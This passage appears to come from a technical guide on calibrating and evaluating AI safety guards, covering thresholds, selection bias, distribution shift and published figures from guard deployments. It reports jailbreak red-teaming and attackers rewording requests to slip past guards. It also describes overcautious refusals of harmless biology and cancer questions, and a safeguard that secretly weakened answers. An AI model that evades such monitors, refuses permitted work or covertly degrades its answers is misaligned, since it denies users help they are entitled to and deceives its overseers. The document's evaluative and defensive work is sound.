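Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, describe a much wider search. A language model writes a set of rules for spotting harmful conversations, tests them on 100 labelled conversations, and edits the rules that failed. If the new rules have a lower F1, the program goes back to the best set so far. Over ten rounds, F1 on the 100 conversations rose from 82% to 93%. On 652 other conversations it was 91%.

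A drop of two points, surprisingly small for a search over free text with only 100 examples, is well within sampling error. That error in F1 is about five points either way with 100 conversations and about two with 652, so the true optimism could be anywhere from nothing to seven or eight points. The published margin of ±1% for the 91% is smaller because it comes from running the guard five times on the same 652 conversations. It therefore reflects only how much the language model's verdicts vary between runs, and not how much the result would vary with other conversations.

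In a second stage, the program adapted the rules to 100 conversations about ethics, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%. Broadhurst and colleagues report no result on other ethics conversations. They mention a held-out split for accepting changes, but the printed algorithm compares the old and new rules on the same conversations it searched for gaps. On 100 conversations, a seven-point rise amounts to correcting about seven verdicts. Some of the gain is probably real, but we can't tell how much.

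### Repeated use of one log

A team usually tries settings one after another. It replays the log, reads the harmful turns that the guard missed, changes the prompt and replays the log again. Because each change depends on the results of the last replay, the guard's measured performance on that log can be far more optimistic than if the team had chosen the same number of settings in advance.

To see how choosing after looking misleads, suppose a team has 100 labelled turns, half of them harmful, and 100 worthless rules that each flag turns by coin toss. The team tests every rule on the log and reverses any that is right less than half the time, so that it flags the turns it used to pass.

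After this step, the average rule is right on 54% of the log's turns, which looks unremarkable, but the best rule is right on about 64%. If the team had stopped there, it would have overstated that rule's accuracy by 14 points.

Instead, the team lets all 100 rules vote and goes with the majority. Each rule has a 54% chance of being right on a given turn, so the number of correct votes averages 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the majority is right about 79% of the time. On new turns the majority would be right 50% of the time, because every rule is still a coin toss.

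The vote adds only one setting to the first 100, but it doubles the optimism because the team built it from what it had learned about the same labels. A correction for having tried 101 settings would not account for this, because it assumes that the team could have listed all the settings before seeing any results.

Editing a guard's prompt to fix the mistakes in a log works in much the same way, although the edits usually have some merit. A rule written to catch six particular messages will catch those six, but replaying the same log can't show whether it will catch others like them. In *Lattice*, the program repeats this editing automatically, so the 93% it reached in construction needs checking on other data.

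A held-out set, labelled data kept aside for one final measurement, loses its value in the same way. Suppose the guard does badly on it, so the team changes the guard and measures again. The second result is not independent of the choice, because the team would have stopped if the first result had been good. After several rounds, the held-out set has become another calibration set. This can happen even when no individual team is careless, if many teams tune their guards against one public benchmark and publish only the versions that score well.

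A team can keep track of the risk by recording every setting it tried on a log, including the ones it dropped, and what it had seen before each change. It can then label new dialogues for the final measurement. This is easier for a chat service than for a medical researcher, because new dialogues arrive every day and replaying them needs no further experiment. Legitimate turns are easy to replace this way, but harmful ones take far more labelling. If one turn in 1,000 is harmful, finding another 40 in unselected traffic takes about 40,000 labelled turns. A team will therefore be most tempted to reuse its harmful turns, which are already too few.

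## Calibration rules with guarantees, and how thresholds fare on new traffic

A team can avoid selection optimism by choosing a setting on some of the logged dialogues and measuring the false-block rate on the others. A calibration rule computes the threshold from the scores of legitimate dialogues to guarantee that the false-block rate stays within a limit. The guarantee holds only if new traffic resembles the calibration set.

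### Splitting the log

The team splits the log into three parts and uses each for one purpose. It tunes the guard on the first, for example by editing the guard's prompt. It sets the threshold on the second, the calibration set, and measures the result once on the third, the held-out set.

All turns of a dialogue should go into the same part of the data split, because they resemble each other. Mishra and colleagues split a benchmark of 1,200 scripted dialogues this way, using 720 to train a guard, 240 to set its threshold and 240 to test it. But different dialogues can also share wording. The researchers had built the benchmark from fixed templates, and one user message appeared 200 times. The guard's area under the ROC curve was 0.993, but it fell to 0.829 when they paraphrased the templates, then retrained and retested the guard. They concluded that the guard had partly memorised the templates.

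A chat log has the same problem if many users paste the same jailbreak prompt. Goehausen and Sousa check for this by repeating their evaluation with near-identical prompts kept in the same part of the data.

The team should also split the dialogues by date, using the oldest for tuning and the newest for the final measurement. This better estimates how a threshold set on past traffic will perform later than a random split, which shows how it would perform on more traffic from the same months.

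When harmful dialogues are scarce, splitting them three ways leaves very few in each part. The example log has only 20, so each part would get six or seven. But the calibration rules in this section use only the scores of legitimate dialogues, so the team can divide the harmful dialogues between tuning and testing, ten in each, and split only the legitimate ones three ways.

### Nested cross-validation

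Nested cross-validation lets a team test on every harmful dialogue without testing a guard on any dialogue used to tune it. The team divides the 200 dialogues into five groups of 40 and sets one group aside. It tunes the guard and chooses a threshold on the other 160, using a further split within them, then tests the tuned guard at that threshold on the 40 it set aside. It repeats this for each group and pools the five sets of results.

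Each group may get a different threshold, so the pooled result measures the procedure for choosing one. Goehausen and Sousa use a simple form of this method, holding back 15% of the training data in each of five rounds to choose a threshold. The median of the five thresholds is 0.5. They also report results at a threshold that limits false blocks to 1%, but their paper is inconsistent about whether they chose this threshold on the held-back data or on the predictions used to report the results. With one threshold and about 12,000 samples, the choice probably has little effect on the results.

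Nesting works only for choices that a program can repeat from scratch. An engineer who has read all 200 dialogues and rewritten the prompt can't forget 40 of them, so the pooled result would still be too favourable.

### Freezing the rule before scoring

Before scoring the calibration set, the team should write down the guard's version, its prompt, the context it receives, the limit on false blocks, and the formula that turns scores into a threshold. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a study of guards for biology assistants, did this for one guard and had an outside authority timestamp the files.

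The rule should also cover calls where the guard returns no usable score. In one of Mahato's tests, a guard built on Claude gave invalid output on 149 of 240 calls. The rule, fixed in advance, counted each failure on a harmless request as a block, so the guard failed the test. All 91 valid outputs were "allow", so someone who decided afterwards to drop the failures could have reported no false blocks.

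### Thresholds with a guarantee

Split conformal calibration takes the scores of $n$ legitimate turns, sorts them from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-a)\rceil$$

where $a$ is the limit on the false-block rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The guard blocks only scores above the threshold. A score equal to it passes, unlike under the at-or-above convention used so far.

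The proof assumes that a new legitimate turn comes from the same source as the $n$ old ones, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$. The guard blocks the new turn only if its score is higher than at least $k$ of the old ones, which has a probability of at most $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$. The rule chooses $k$ so that this is never more than $a$. Tied scores can only lower the probability.

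For a limit of 1%, the rule needs at least 99 legitimate scores. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest of them. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no score in the set is high enough to be the threshold.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 99 scores, the true false-block rate averages 1%, but it has a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

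The Neyman-Pearson order-statistic rule, which Tong, Feng and Li proposed in 2018, makes a stronger promise. It keeps the true rate within the limit with a stated confidence for the threshold the team actually gets. Suppose the threshold is the $j$-th highest of the $n$ legitimate scores. The true rate exceeds $a$ with probability at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\binom{n}{i}a^{i}(1-a)^{n-i}$$

and the rule uses the largest $j$ that keeps this sum at or below, say, 5%. Even the highest score, $j=1$, is good enough only if $(1-a)^n$ is at most 5%. At a limit of 1%, that takes 299 legitimate scores.

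The margin from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality is too wide for a limit this tight. With 1,000 legitimate turns, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 18,000 turns.

Fixing a short list of thresholds in advance requires far less data. The team computes an exact upper limit on each threshold's false-block rate and divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the thresholds. With 22 thresholds and 1,000 legitimate turns, it could certify a false-block rate of at most 1% for any threshold with no more than one false block.

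The next table applies the rules, with a limit of 1%, to the example log's 960 legitimate turns, as if the turns were independent and no scores tied.

| Rule | Legitimate turns it can block in the log | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the limit on the log | 9 | about 40% to 50% |
| Split conformal | 8 | about 38% |
| Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence | 4 | about 4% |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, 95% confidence | can't certify 1% | |

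Conformal calibration allows only one fewer block than simply meeting the limit on the log. With this much data, most of the extra protection comes from requiring confidence that the limit will hold.

#### Calibrating on dialogues

The proofs assume that the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Turns from the same dialogue break this assumption, so it is safer to calibrate on the highest score in each legitimate dialogue. The rule then limits the share of legitimate dialogues that the guard interrupts.

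The example log has 180 dialogues without harm. That is enough for the conformal rule at 1%, which would set the threshold at the highest of the 180 scores. It is too few for the Neyman-Pearson rule at 1%, because the lowest limit that rule can guarantee from 180 dialogues at 95% confidence is about 1.7%.

#### No promise about recall

None of these rules guarantees recall, because they don't use the scores of harmful turns. In the example log, a threshold that blocks four legitimate turns lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so its recall could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

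A team could apply the same mathematics to harmful scores instead. If the guard blocks everything at or above the lowest of 29 independent harmful scores, its recall is at least 90% with 95% confidence. But this rule does not limit the false-block rate, and people who want harmful answers have a reason to change their wording until the new turns no longer resemble the old ones.

### A test on emails

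In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested conformal calibration on public collections of legitimate, phishing and spam emails, scored by three language models. They set the conformal threshold on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested it on 7,991 others, about half of them legitimate. For comparison, they chose an ordinary threshold using a separate validation set. The limit on false blocks was 1%.

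| Scoring model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false blocks | Ordinary threshold: recall | Conformal: false blocks | Conformal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds stayed within the limit, but with GPT-4o the guard missed almost half of the unwanted email. Bista and colleagues say they would not use GPT-4o's scores at this limit.

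Coarse scores cause this loss. GPT-4o gave only ten different values, so moving the threshold by one step adds or removes a large group of emails with the same score. One threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and the next flagged 1.5%. Every limit from 0.1% to 1% therefore gave the same threshold and the same 56.4% recall. Claude's threshold was the same for limits of 1% and 5%.

The conformal guarantee probably isn't the main reason for the improvement over the ordinary threshold. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so an ordinary threshold that met the 1% limit would have flagged at most 17 of them. By chance alone, such a threshold would hardly ever then flag 4.0% of similar emails, as Claude's did.

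A more likely cause is that the ordinary rule flagged every email tied at the threshold, while the conformal rule flags only scores above it. Another test fits this explanation. Making GPT-4o's scores vary randomly and averaging three runs raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105, and the ordinary threshold's false-block rate fell from 3.6% to 1.9%. If ties are the cause, a team could get much of the benefit by letting emails that score exactly at the threshold pass.

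Averaging also raised the conformal threshold's recall, from 28.5% with one random run to 73.2% with three, at nearly the same false-block rate. It requires three model calls per email. Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% without extra calls, but the verdict on 17.2% of emails then depended on the random draw.

Bista and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set for BERT. With 100 legitimate emails, the false-block rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some thresholds exceeded the limit. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. They recommend at least 1,000 examples, though the formula requires only 99.

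### A budget met by a guard that caught nothing

A guard can stay within a false-block limit and still be useless. Mahato allowed each guard to intervene on up to 20% of harmless biology questions, with the assistant's own refusals counted toward that limit. Calibration used 90 questions and testing used 91 others. Mahato tried 22 thresholds for each of 24 guard-assistant pairs and calculated an exact upper confidence bound on the intervention rate for each, corrected for all 528 combinations. The rule then selected the lowest threshold whose bound was no more than 20%.

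One of the guards was a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian that detects toxic language. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the assistant, the rule gave a threshold of 0.25, and the guard intervened on 4 of the 91 test questions (4.4%). With o4-mini, the threshold was 0.20 and the guard intervened on 7.7% of the questions. Both rates are well within the budget.

Mahato then measured selectivity, the share of risky prompts blocked minus the share of harmless prompts blocked, on 47 sets of prompts with matching topics. It was zero with both assistants because the guard blocked none of these prompts. A toxicity detector may be unsuited to polite questions about biology. The guard also read at most 512 tokens, which truncated 134 of the 141 inputs with Gemini and 105 of the 141 with o4-mini, so the experiment can't separate the effect of truncation from that of using a toxicity detector.

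The correction for many comparisons also made certification noticeably harder. With 90 calibration questions, even a guard that blocked none of them had an upper limit of 9.8%, so no result could have certified a 5% budget. When Mahato increased the number of pairs from 16 to 24 by adding other guards, the threshold for an unchanged Claude-based guard with o4-mini rose from 0.35 to 0.75, and its selectivity fell from 57 points to 28. Each guard or setting makes the rule stricter for all the others, so a team should use its tuning data to drop weak candidates before it calibrates.

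The rule correctly returned no threshold for the two Claude models that served as assistants, because the models themselves refused about a third of the harmless questions. No guard setting could undo those refusals.

### When the new traffic is different

A small change in traffic can push the false-block rate above a tight limit. Suppose a threshold blocks 1% of legitimate dialogues, and next month 2% of legitimate dialogues are of a new kind that the guard always blocks. The false-block rate rises to about 3%.

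Bista and colleagues give a general bound on the false-block rate. It is at most $a+\varepsilon$ if the calibration and new distributions differ by $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. This bound is often too loose to use. When they calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-block rate was 2.1% instead of 1%, yet a simple classifier could tell their email collections apart with 97.7% accuracy, which suggests that $\varepsilon$ was large. The false-block rate depends on how many new legitimate scores lie above the threshold, and texts can differ in many ways without changing that.

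Mahato reports a more serious failure. Two guards had met the 20% budget on ordinary biology tasks, with held-out intervention rates of 3.7% and 0%. Mahato then kept both thresholds unchanged and tested the guards on 104 new harmless questions, each paired with an adversarially framed one. The intervention rates rose to 40.4% and 29.8%.

The assistant, Claude Opus 4.5, refused 31 of the 104 questions before either guard saw them, which accounts for the whole 29.8%. The other guard added 11 interventions, all invalid outputs that counted as blocks. None of these refusals or blocks came from a guard's score. A team that promises users a limit on wrongful refusals therefore has to recheck the whole system when the mix of questions changes.

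#### A threshold set on synthetic dialogues

Mishra and colleagues tested how well thresholds chosen on scripted dialogues work on real conversations. They set each threshold to catch 90% of the harmful dialogues in their validation set, then applied it to about 1,000 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared.

The guard's threshold was 0.993 on the original templates and 0.643 on the paraphrased ones. At 0.643, it flagged 20% of the ShareGPT conversations. Another variant was trained to keep information about a dialogue's attack type out of its internal state. Its threshold moved only from 0.667 to 0.697, and at 0.697 it flagged none of the ShareGPT conversations.

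The variant's success didn't last when the benchmark grew from three types of attack to five.

| Benchmark used to set the threshold | Standard guard: threshold | Standard guard: ShareGPT flagged | Variant: threshold | Variant: ShareGPT flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased, three attack types | 0.643 | 20% | 0.697 | 0% |
| Paraphrased, five attack types | 0.509 | 80% | 0.476 | 100% |

The paper is also inconsistent about the original templates. In its text, the standard guard flagged 11.6% of ShareGPT conversations and the variant flagged none, but in its table the figures are 0% and 60%. The paper therefore offers weak evidence that training for invariance makes a threshold transferable, but much stronger evidence that a threshold set on scripted attacks can fail on ordinary chat. In another of its tests, a simpler guard with a threshold from a different set of attacks flagged all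 120 harmless conversations.

Their remedy is to set the threshold on the ShareGPT conversations themselves, much as the conformal rule does. This gave the variant a threshold of 0.492, which flagged none of those conversations. The order-statistic rule then puts the true flag rate on similar conversations at no more than 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But they had removed conversations with unsafe keywords, so this bound may not hold for harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

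The variant flagged every ShareGPT conversation at 0.476 and none at 0.492, so practically all of them scored between those thresholds. A slight shift in scores could take the guard from no false blocks to blocking everyone. Mishra and colleagues also report recall of 90% at 0.476 and 100% at 0.492, which is suspect because raising the threshold can't increase recall. One of the figures may be a target instead of a measurement, or the two rows may come from different models.

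#### New kinds of harm

A change in harmful traffic doesn't affect the false-block guarantee, but it can greatly reduce recall. Mishra and colleagues applied the standard guard, with its threshold chosen from scripted dialogues, to 750 attacks written by people. At that threshold, the guard had caught 90% of the harmful scripted dialogues, but it caught only 20.7% of these attacks. It flagged 1.8% of 222 harmless conversations of the same length, so a team monitoring only false blocks would have thought the guard was working well.

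The guard still ranked the conversations well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.919. Lowering the threshold could have recovered most of the lost recall, but with many false blocks. Catching 90% of the human-written attacks would have meant flagging 16.2% of the harmless conversations.

### Measuring whether a threshold transfers

Goehausen and Sousa propose a measure of how well a single threshold suits different kinds of traffic, which they apply to their own product, Gate AI. For each data source $s$, they find the threshold $\theta_s$ that gives the target false-block rate on that source alone. They then report the spread

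$$\sigma_\theta=\mathrm{stddev}\big(\theta_s-\theta\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the shared threshold. They interpret a small spread as a sign that the shared threshold transfers.

The measure has two weaknesses. Subtracting the same $\theta$ from every $\theta_s$ doesn't change the standard deviation, so the spread would be zero even if every source needed a threshold 0.3 higher than the shared one. The distance between thresholds is also a poor guide to how many people the guard would block. For Mishra and colleagues' variant, thresholds 0.016 apart gave false-block rates of 0% and 100%, but a difference of 0.2 might hardly matter for a guard with few scores near the threshold.

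It is more useful to apply the shared threshold to every source and report each source's false-block rate with its interval. In its own log, the team can treat languages, products or months as sources. It can also leave one source out of calibration, set the threshold on the rest, and measure the false-block rate on the omitted source. Repeating this for each source gives some idea of the false-block rate on kinds of traffic the team hasn't seen. Goehausen and Sousa similarly train their detector without one source and then test it on that source. Their detector did much worse on a benchmark built around role-play.

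### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A guard can meet a limit on its overall false-block rate while wrongly blocking a minority of users much more often. Suppose crime writers account for 10% of legitimate dialogues, and the guard interrupts 6% of theirs but only 0.4% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.96%, which meets a 1% limit, but the rate for crime writers is 15 times that for other users.

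Calibrating a separate threshold for each group would fix this, but each group would need enough data of its own. Certifying a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 299 legitimate dialogues per group, or 2,990 for ten groups. Even then, the chance that at least one of the ten groups exceeds its limit could be as high as 40%. To have 95% confidence in all ten at once, the team needs 528 dialogues per group, or 5,280 in total.

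A compromise is to adjust a shared score slightly for each group. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that learns what safe prompts look like inside a language model and flags prompts that look unusual. It sorts prompts into clusters but uses one threshold for all of them. Because unsafe prompts were concentrated in a few clusters, the researchers shifted and rescaled the scores in each cluster, using a labelled set smaller than 1% of the data, and they report a large improvement. Fitting these two numbers per cluster takes less data than setting a new threshold at the extreme end of each cluster's scores, but the adjusted scores have no conformal guarantee unless the team recalibrates afterwards. Chen, Kur and colleagues also warn that using more clusters leaves fewer examples in each.

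Another problem arises when users can choose their own group. If the guard is more lenient with people who say they are novelists, someone who wants a harmful answer will claim to be one. It seems safer to base groups on things that are harder to fake, such as language or the product in use.

A team should start by measuring each group's false-block rate at the shared threshold. A separate threshold is worth the data it requires only if the group's rate is clearly too high and the group is large enough to calibrate.

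### When to recalibrate

Anything that changes the guard's scores calls for a new calibration, including a new model version, an edited prompt or a longer history for the guard to read. If the guard scores the assistant's replies, a new assistant also changes the scores. Bista and colleagues' procedure is to train and validate the scorer, freeze it, calibrate it on fresh legitimate data, and only then deploy it.

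Traffic can change even if the software doesn't, and a replay can show how quickly. The team sets a threshold on January's legitimate dialogues and applies it unchanged to those from February, March and April. If the false-block rate stays near 1% through March and reaches 2% in April, recalibrating every two months would be reasonable.

Between calibrations, the share of turns that the guard blocks is a useful warning sign because it needs no labels. If harm is rare, most blocks at a 1% false-block rate are mistakes. In 10,000 turns, the team would expect about 100 false blocks, give or take 20 if mistakes were independent. Mistakes cluster, so the actual range is wider. A rise well beyond that range could mean that legitimate traffic has changed or that attacks have increased, and labelling a sample of the blocked turns shows which.

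The new calibration set has its own biases. Legitimate examples often come from turns that the old guard passed or a reviewer cleared, so the set may lack difficult harmless turns, which would make the threshold too low. The team should draw dialogues at random before looking at the guard's decisions.

Frequent recalibration weakens a guarantee with a stated confidence level. If a team sets a new threshold every week at 95% confidence, two or three of the year's 52 thresholds may violate the limit. Recalibrating only when the results look bad, and stopping once they look good, brings back selection optimism. The team should fix the schedule and the triggers in advance.

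Recall needs a separate check, because a falling block rate could mean either that there are fewer attacks or that the guard no longer recognises some of them. To check recall, the team has to label some of the turns the guard passed or test the guard on newly written attacks. If recall has dropped, recalibrating on legitimate turns won't restore it.

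## Records from deployed guards

Once a guard is live, its own log becomes the main evidence of how well it works. Reviewers usually read only the turns the guard flagged, so they don't label the harmful turns it passed, and the log makes the guard look better than it is.

### When reviewers read only flagged turns

In another invented log of 100,000 turns, the guard flagged 1,000. Reviewers read all 1,000 and found 300 harmful. They also read a random 500 of the 99,000 unflagged turns and found 2 harmful.

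The guard's recall is an estimated 43%. It caught 300 harmful turns, and two of the 500 unflagged turns that somebody read were also harmful. Each of those 500 represents 198 of the 99,000 unflagged turns, so the guard missed about 396 harmful turns, and recall is 300/(300 + 396). Counting only the turns that somebody read would give 300/302, or 99%.

The unweighted false-block rate makes the guard look worse than it is. Reviewers read 1,198 legitimate turns, of which the guard had flagged 700, or 58%. After weighting the sample, the rate is 700 out of about 99,300, or 0.7%. Precision is 30% and needs no correction, because reviewers read every flagged turn.

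Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It occurs when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. The correction is to weight each reviewed turn by $w_i$, which is one divided by the turn's probability of being reviewed:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\sum_{\text{harmful and flagged}}w_i}{\sum_{\text{harmful}}w_i}$$

Both sums cover only reviewed turns. Here a flagged turn has a weight of 1 and a sampled unflagged turn has a weight of 198. The correction works only if the team sampled turns at random and knows each turn's probability of being selected. A turn reviewed because a user complained has no known probability, so the team has to leave it out of the estimate.

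The corrected figure is very imprecise because it depends on two turns. The exact interval for 2 in 500 is 0.05% to 1.4%, so the guard missed between about 50 and 1,420 harmful turns, and recall could be roughly 17% to 86%. If the true share is 0.4%, reviewers would also have a 13% chance of finding no harmful turns in the sample and estimating recall at 100%.

### Sampling more heavily below the threshold

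Suppose the guard's threshold is 0.7, and 4,000 of the unflagged turns scored between 0.3 and 0.7. A random sample of 500 unflagged turns would include about 20 of them. Reviewers could instead read 200 of these 4,000 turns and 300 of the 95,000 that scored lower. If they find 18 harmful turns in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 360 missed harmful turns, because they read one in 20 turns from the first group. The estimated recall is then 45%.

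This sample is much more useful for deciding whether to lower the threshold. A threshold of 0.3 would catch about 360 more harmful turns and block about 3,640 more legitimate ones, or about 10 legitimate turns blocked for each extra harmful turn caught. The exact interval for this ratio is about 6 to 17, which is narrow enough to use in the cost rule. If the team had only the 20 turns from the random sample, 2 of them harmful, the interval would be about 2 to 80.

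Overall recall is still uncertain. Finding no harm in 300 low-scoring turns is compatible with a harm rate of up to 1%. At that rate, 950 of the 95,000 low-scoring turns would be harmful, and recall would be about 19%. The team should keep sampling low-scoring turns because a successful attack on the guard would produce a low score.

### Errors by labellers

When harm is rare, labels that are 99% accurate can still make an estimate of recall far too low. Suppose reviewers mark 1% of legitimate turns as harmful. In the random sample of 500, they would report about seven harmful turns, five of them mistakes. The estimate of missed harm would rise from 396 turns to about 1,390, and estimated recall would fall from 43% to 18%.

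Overlooking harm distorts the recall estimate less, provided that reviewers overlook it equally often in flagged and unflagged turns. If they miss 20% of harmful turns in both groups, they count 240 flagged harmful turns and estimate 317 unflagged ones, so estimated recall is still 43%. But harmful turns that the guard misses are probably harder for people to recognise too, and reviewers who can see the guard's score may defer to it. Both effects make recall look too high. The team can reduce the second by hiding the scores and mixing flagged and unflagged turns in one queue.

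There is a formula for correcting label errors. If reviewers mark a share $q$ of turns as harmful, wrongly mark a share $\alpha$ of legitimate turns, and recognise a share $\beta$ of harmful ones, then

$$\text{true share harmful}=\frac{q-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}$$

With $q$ at 1.4%, $\alpha$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 100%, the true share is 0.4%. If $\alpha$ is 1.3% instead, the true share falls to 0.1% and recall rises from 43% to 75%. Few teams know their reviewers' error rate that precisely. It is easier to have a second person reread the seven unflagged turns the first reviewer marked harmful, although this won't recover harmful turns the first reviewer missed.

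A language model can label all 99,000 unflagged turns, which removes the sampling error but not the label errors. At the same 1% error rate, it would wrongly mark about 990 legitimate turns as harmful, more than twice the number of real misses.

Models can also make systematic mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outsiders to get forbidden answers past a guard made by Anthropic. A language model graded the answers by checking them against lists of expected details. Many high-scoring attackers relied on long answers or innocent rewordings that matched the lists. The researchers think much of this material was far less helpful than the scores implied.

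When the labeller is another guard, the replay measures recall only relative to that guard. Claude now assesses the safety of each conversation after it replies, and Anthropic uses these assessments for monitoring, not blocking. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessments on one model identify 78% of the conversations flagged by a more expensive classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Suppose the expensive classifier is always right when it flags something but finds only 80% of harmful conversations. True recall would then be between 62% and 82%, depending on how many of the 20% missed by the classifier Claude finds. Since Karne found that guards and assistants tend to miss the same requests, the lower end seems more likely.

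A labeller built differently from the guard should reveal more of the guard's misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on attempted attacks from two language models trained as guards and from a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the assistant's internal activations. The two language models' scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores did with those of the model it was paired with.

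### Shadow running

A shadow run scores live traffic without blocking it, so it covers new attacks and new kinds of legitimate use that a replay of last month's dialogues would miss. The guard also gets the context it would have in service, such as long histories and attached files, which a stored log may lack. The team can measure delays and computing costs, and compare several versions of the guard on the same turns.

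A shadow run still doesn't show how people react to a block. When the shadow guard flags a turn, the user still gets an answer and carries on, so for retry guards, the record has the same gap as a replay. Attackers also have no reason to work around a guard that never stops them.

A shadow run doesn't produce labels either. It directly gives only a flag rate, the share of turns the guard flags, rightly or wrongly. If the guard flags 0.05% of all turns, its false blocks can't exceed that share, but the flag rate doesn't show how much harm the guard missed.

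### Production figures for constitutional classifiers

A constitutional classifier is a guard trained on examples that a language model writes from a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's two papers report refusal rates for seven versions, which mainly target content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Version | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
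| 2025 prototype | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% |
| 2025 improved version | False-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons only | Extra refusals in 5,000 random conversations | 0.38 points |
| 2026 test of the older design | Share of production queries refused | 0.073% |
| 2026 single classifier that reads question and answer together | Share of production queries refused | 0.038% |
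| 2026 two-stage version | Share of production queries refused | 0.036% |
| 2026 final version | Share of production queries flagged in a shadow run | 0.050% |

The assistant refused 19 more conversations in 5,000 with the guard than without it, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Treating these refusals as independent events gives an interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase includes every extra refusal, so the false-block rate is lower if any of the 19 requests were harmful. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase for questions about chemistry.

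They chose the thresholds with a version of the capped-rate rule, taking the combination of input and output thresholds that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits. Two limits were for WildChat, one for single messages and one for longer conversations, and the third was for a benchmark of harmless prompts that look risky.

The best-known safety result comes from a prototype guard that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts against it, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. The version that added 0.38 percentage points of refusals was tested against automated attacks instead. The system refused over 95% of those attacks with this guard, compared with 14% without it.

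Cunningham and colleagues tested the final version in a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They call this substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%, but the earlier figure is per conversation. If a conversation has eight queries and mistakes are independent, a rate of 0.05% per query gives a 0.4% chance of at least one flag, so the two guards could be about equally strict.

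The paper's own test of the older design gives a fairer comparison. The older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so the final version reduced refusals by about a third, and two of the intermediate versions refused even fewer. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the final version adds only 3.5% as much as the older design did.

Since a shadow run can't measure recall, paid attackers also tested the final version. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-stage version. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none nearly half the time, so these results don't show that the final version is harder to beat.

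In the final version, a linear probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which helps decide what to flag. To get more examples near the threshold, reviewers could easily oversample the exchanges that the probe passes on but the system doesn't flag.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic chose a strict setting for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The model's guards check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train rival models on its answers. When a guard flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this fallback happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

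According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation that falls back to an older model stays there until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the guard again. A count of sessions with a fallback therefore doesn't show how much of each session the older, weaker model handled. The guards also read files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a fallback, and a replay of typed messages alone would miss such cases.

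Complaints began within hours. IlSoftware.it reported that researchers, developers and security specialists were describing many false positives. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards. A journalist wrote in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that asking "What is protein?" had led to a downgrade, though the same question soon worked normally.

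#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first reversed a separate safeguard that secretly weakened answers about developing advanced language models. It told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It apologized for this safeguard, not for the strict setting on biology, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the guards.

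The later changes affected how often the guards act.

| 2026 | Change | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | New cybersecurity guard to block a reported jailbreak | More harmless coding and debugging requests flagged, with no figure |
| 7 August | Narrower biology guard | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in tests across Anthropic's products |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may search for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
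| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the June change, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) the August change, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* the September change. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the November figure, which combines falls of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and 40% in biology blocks.

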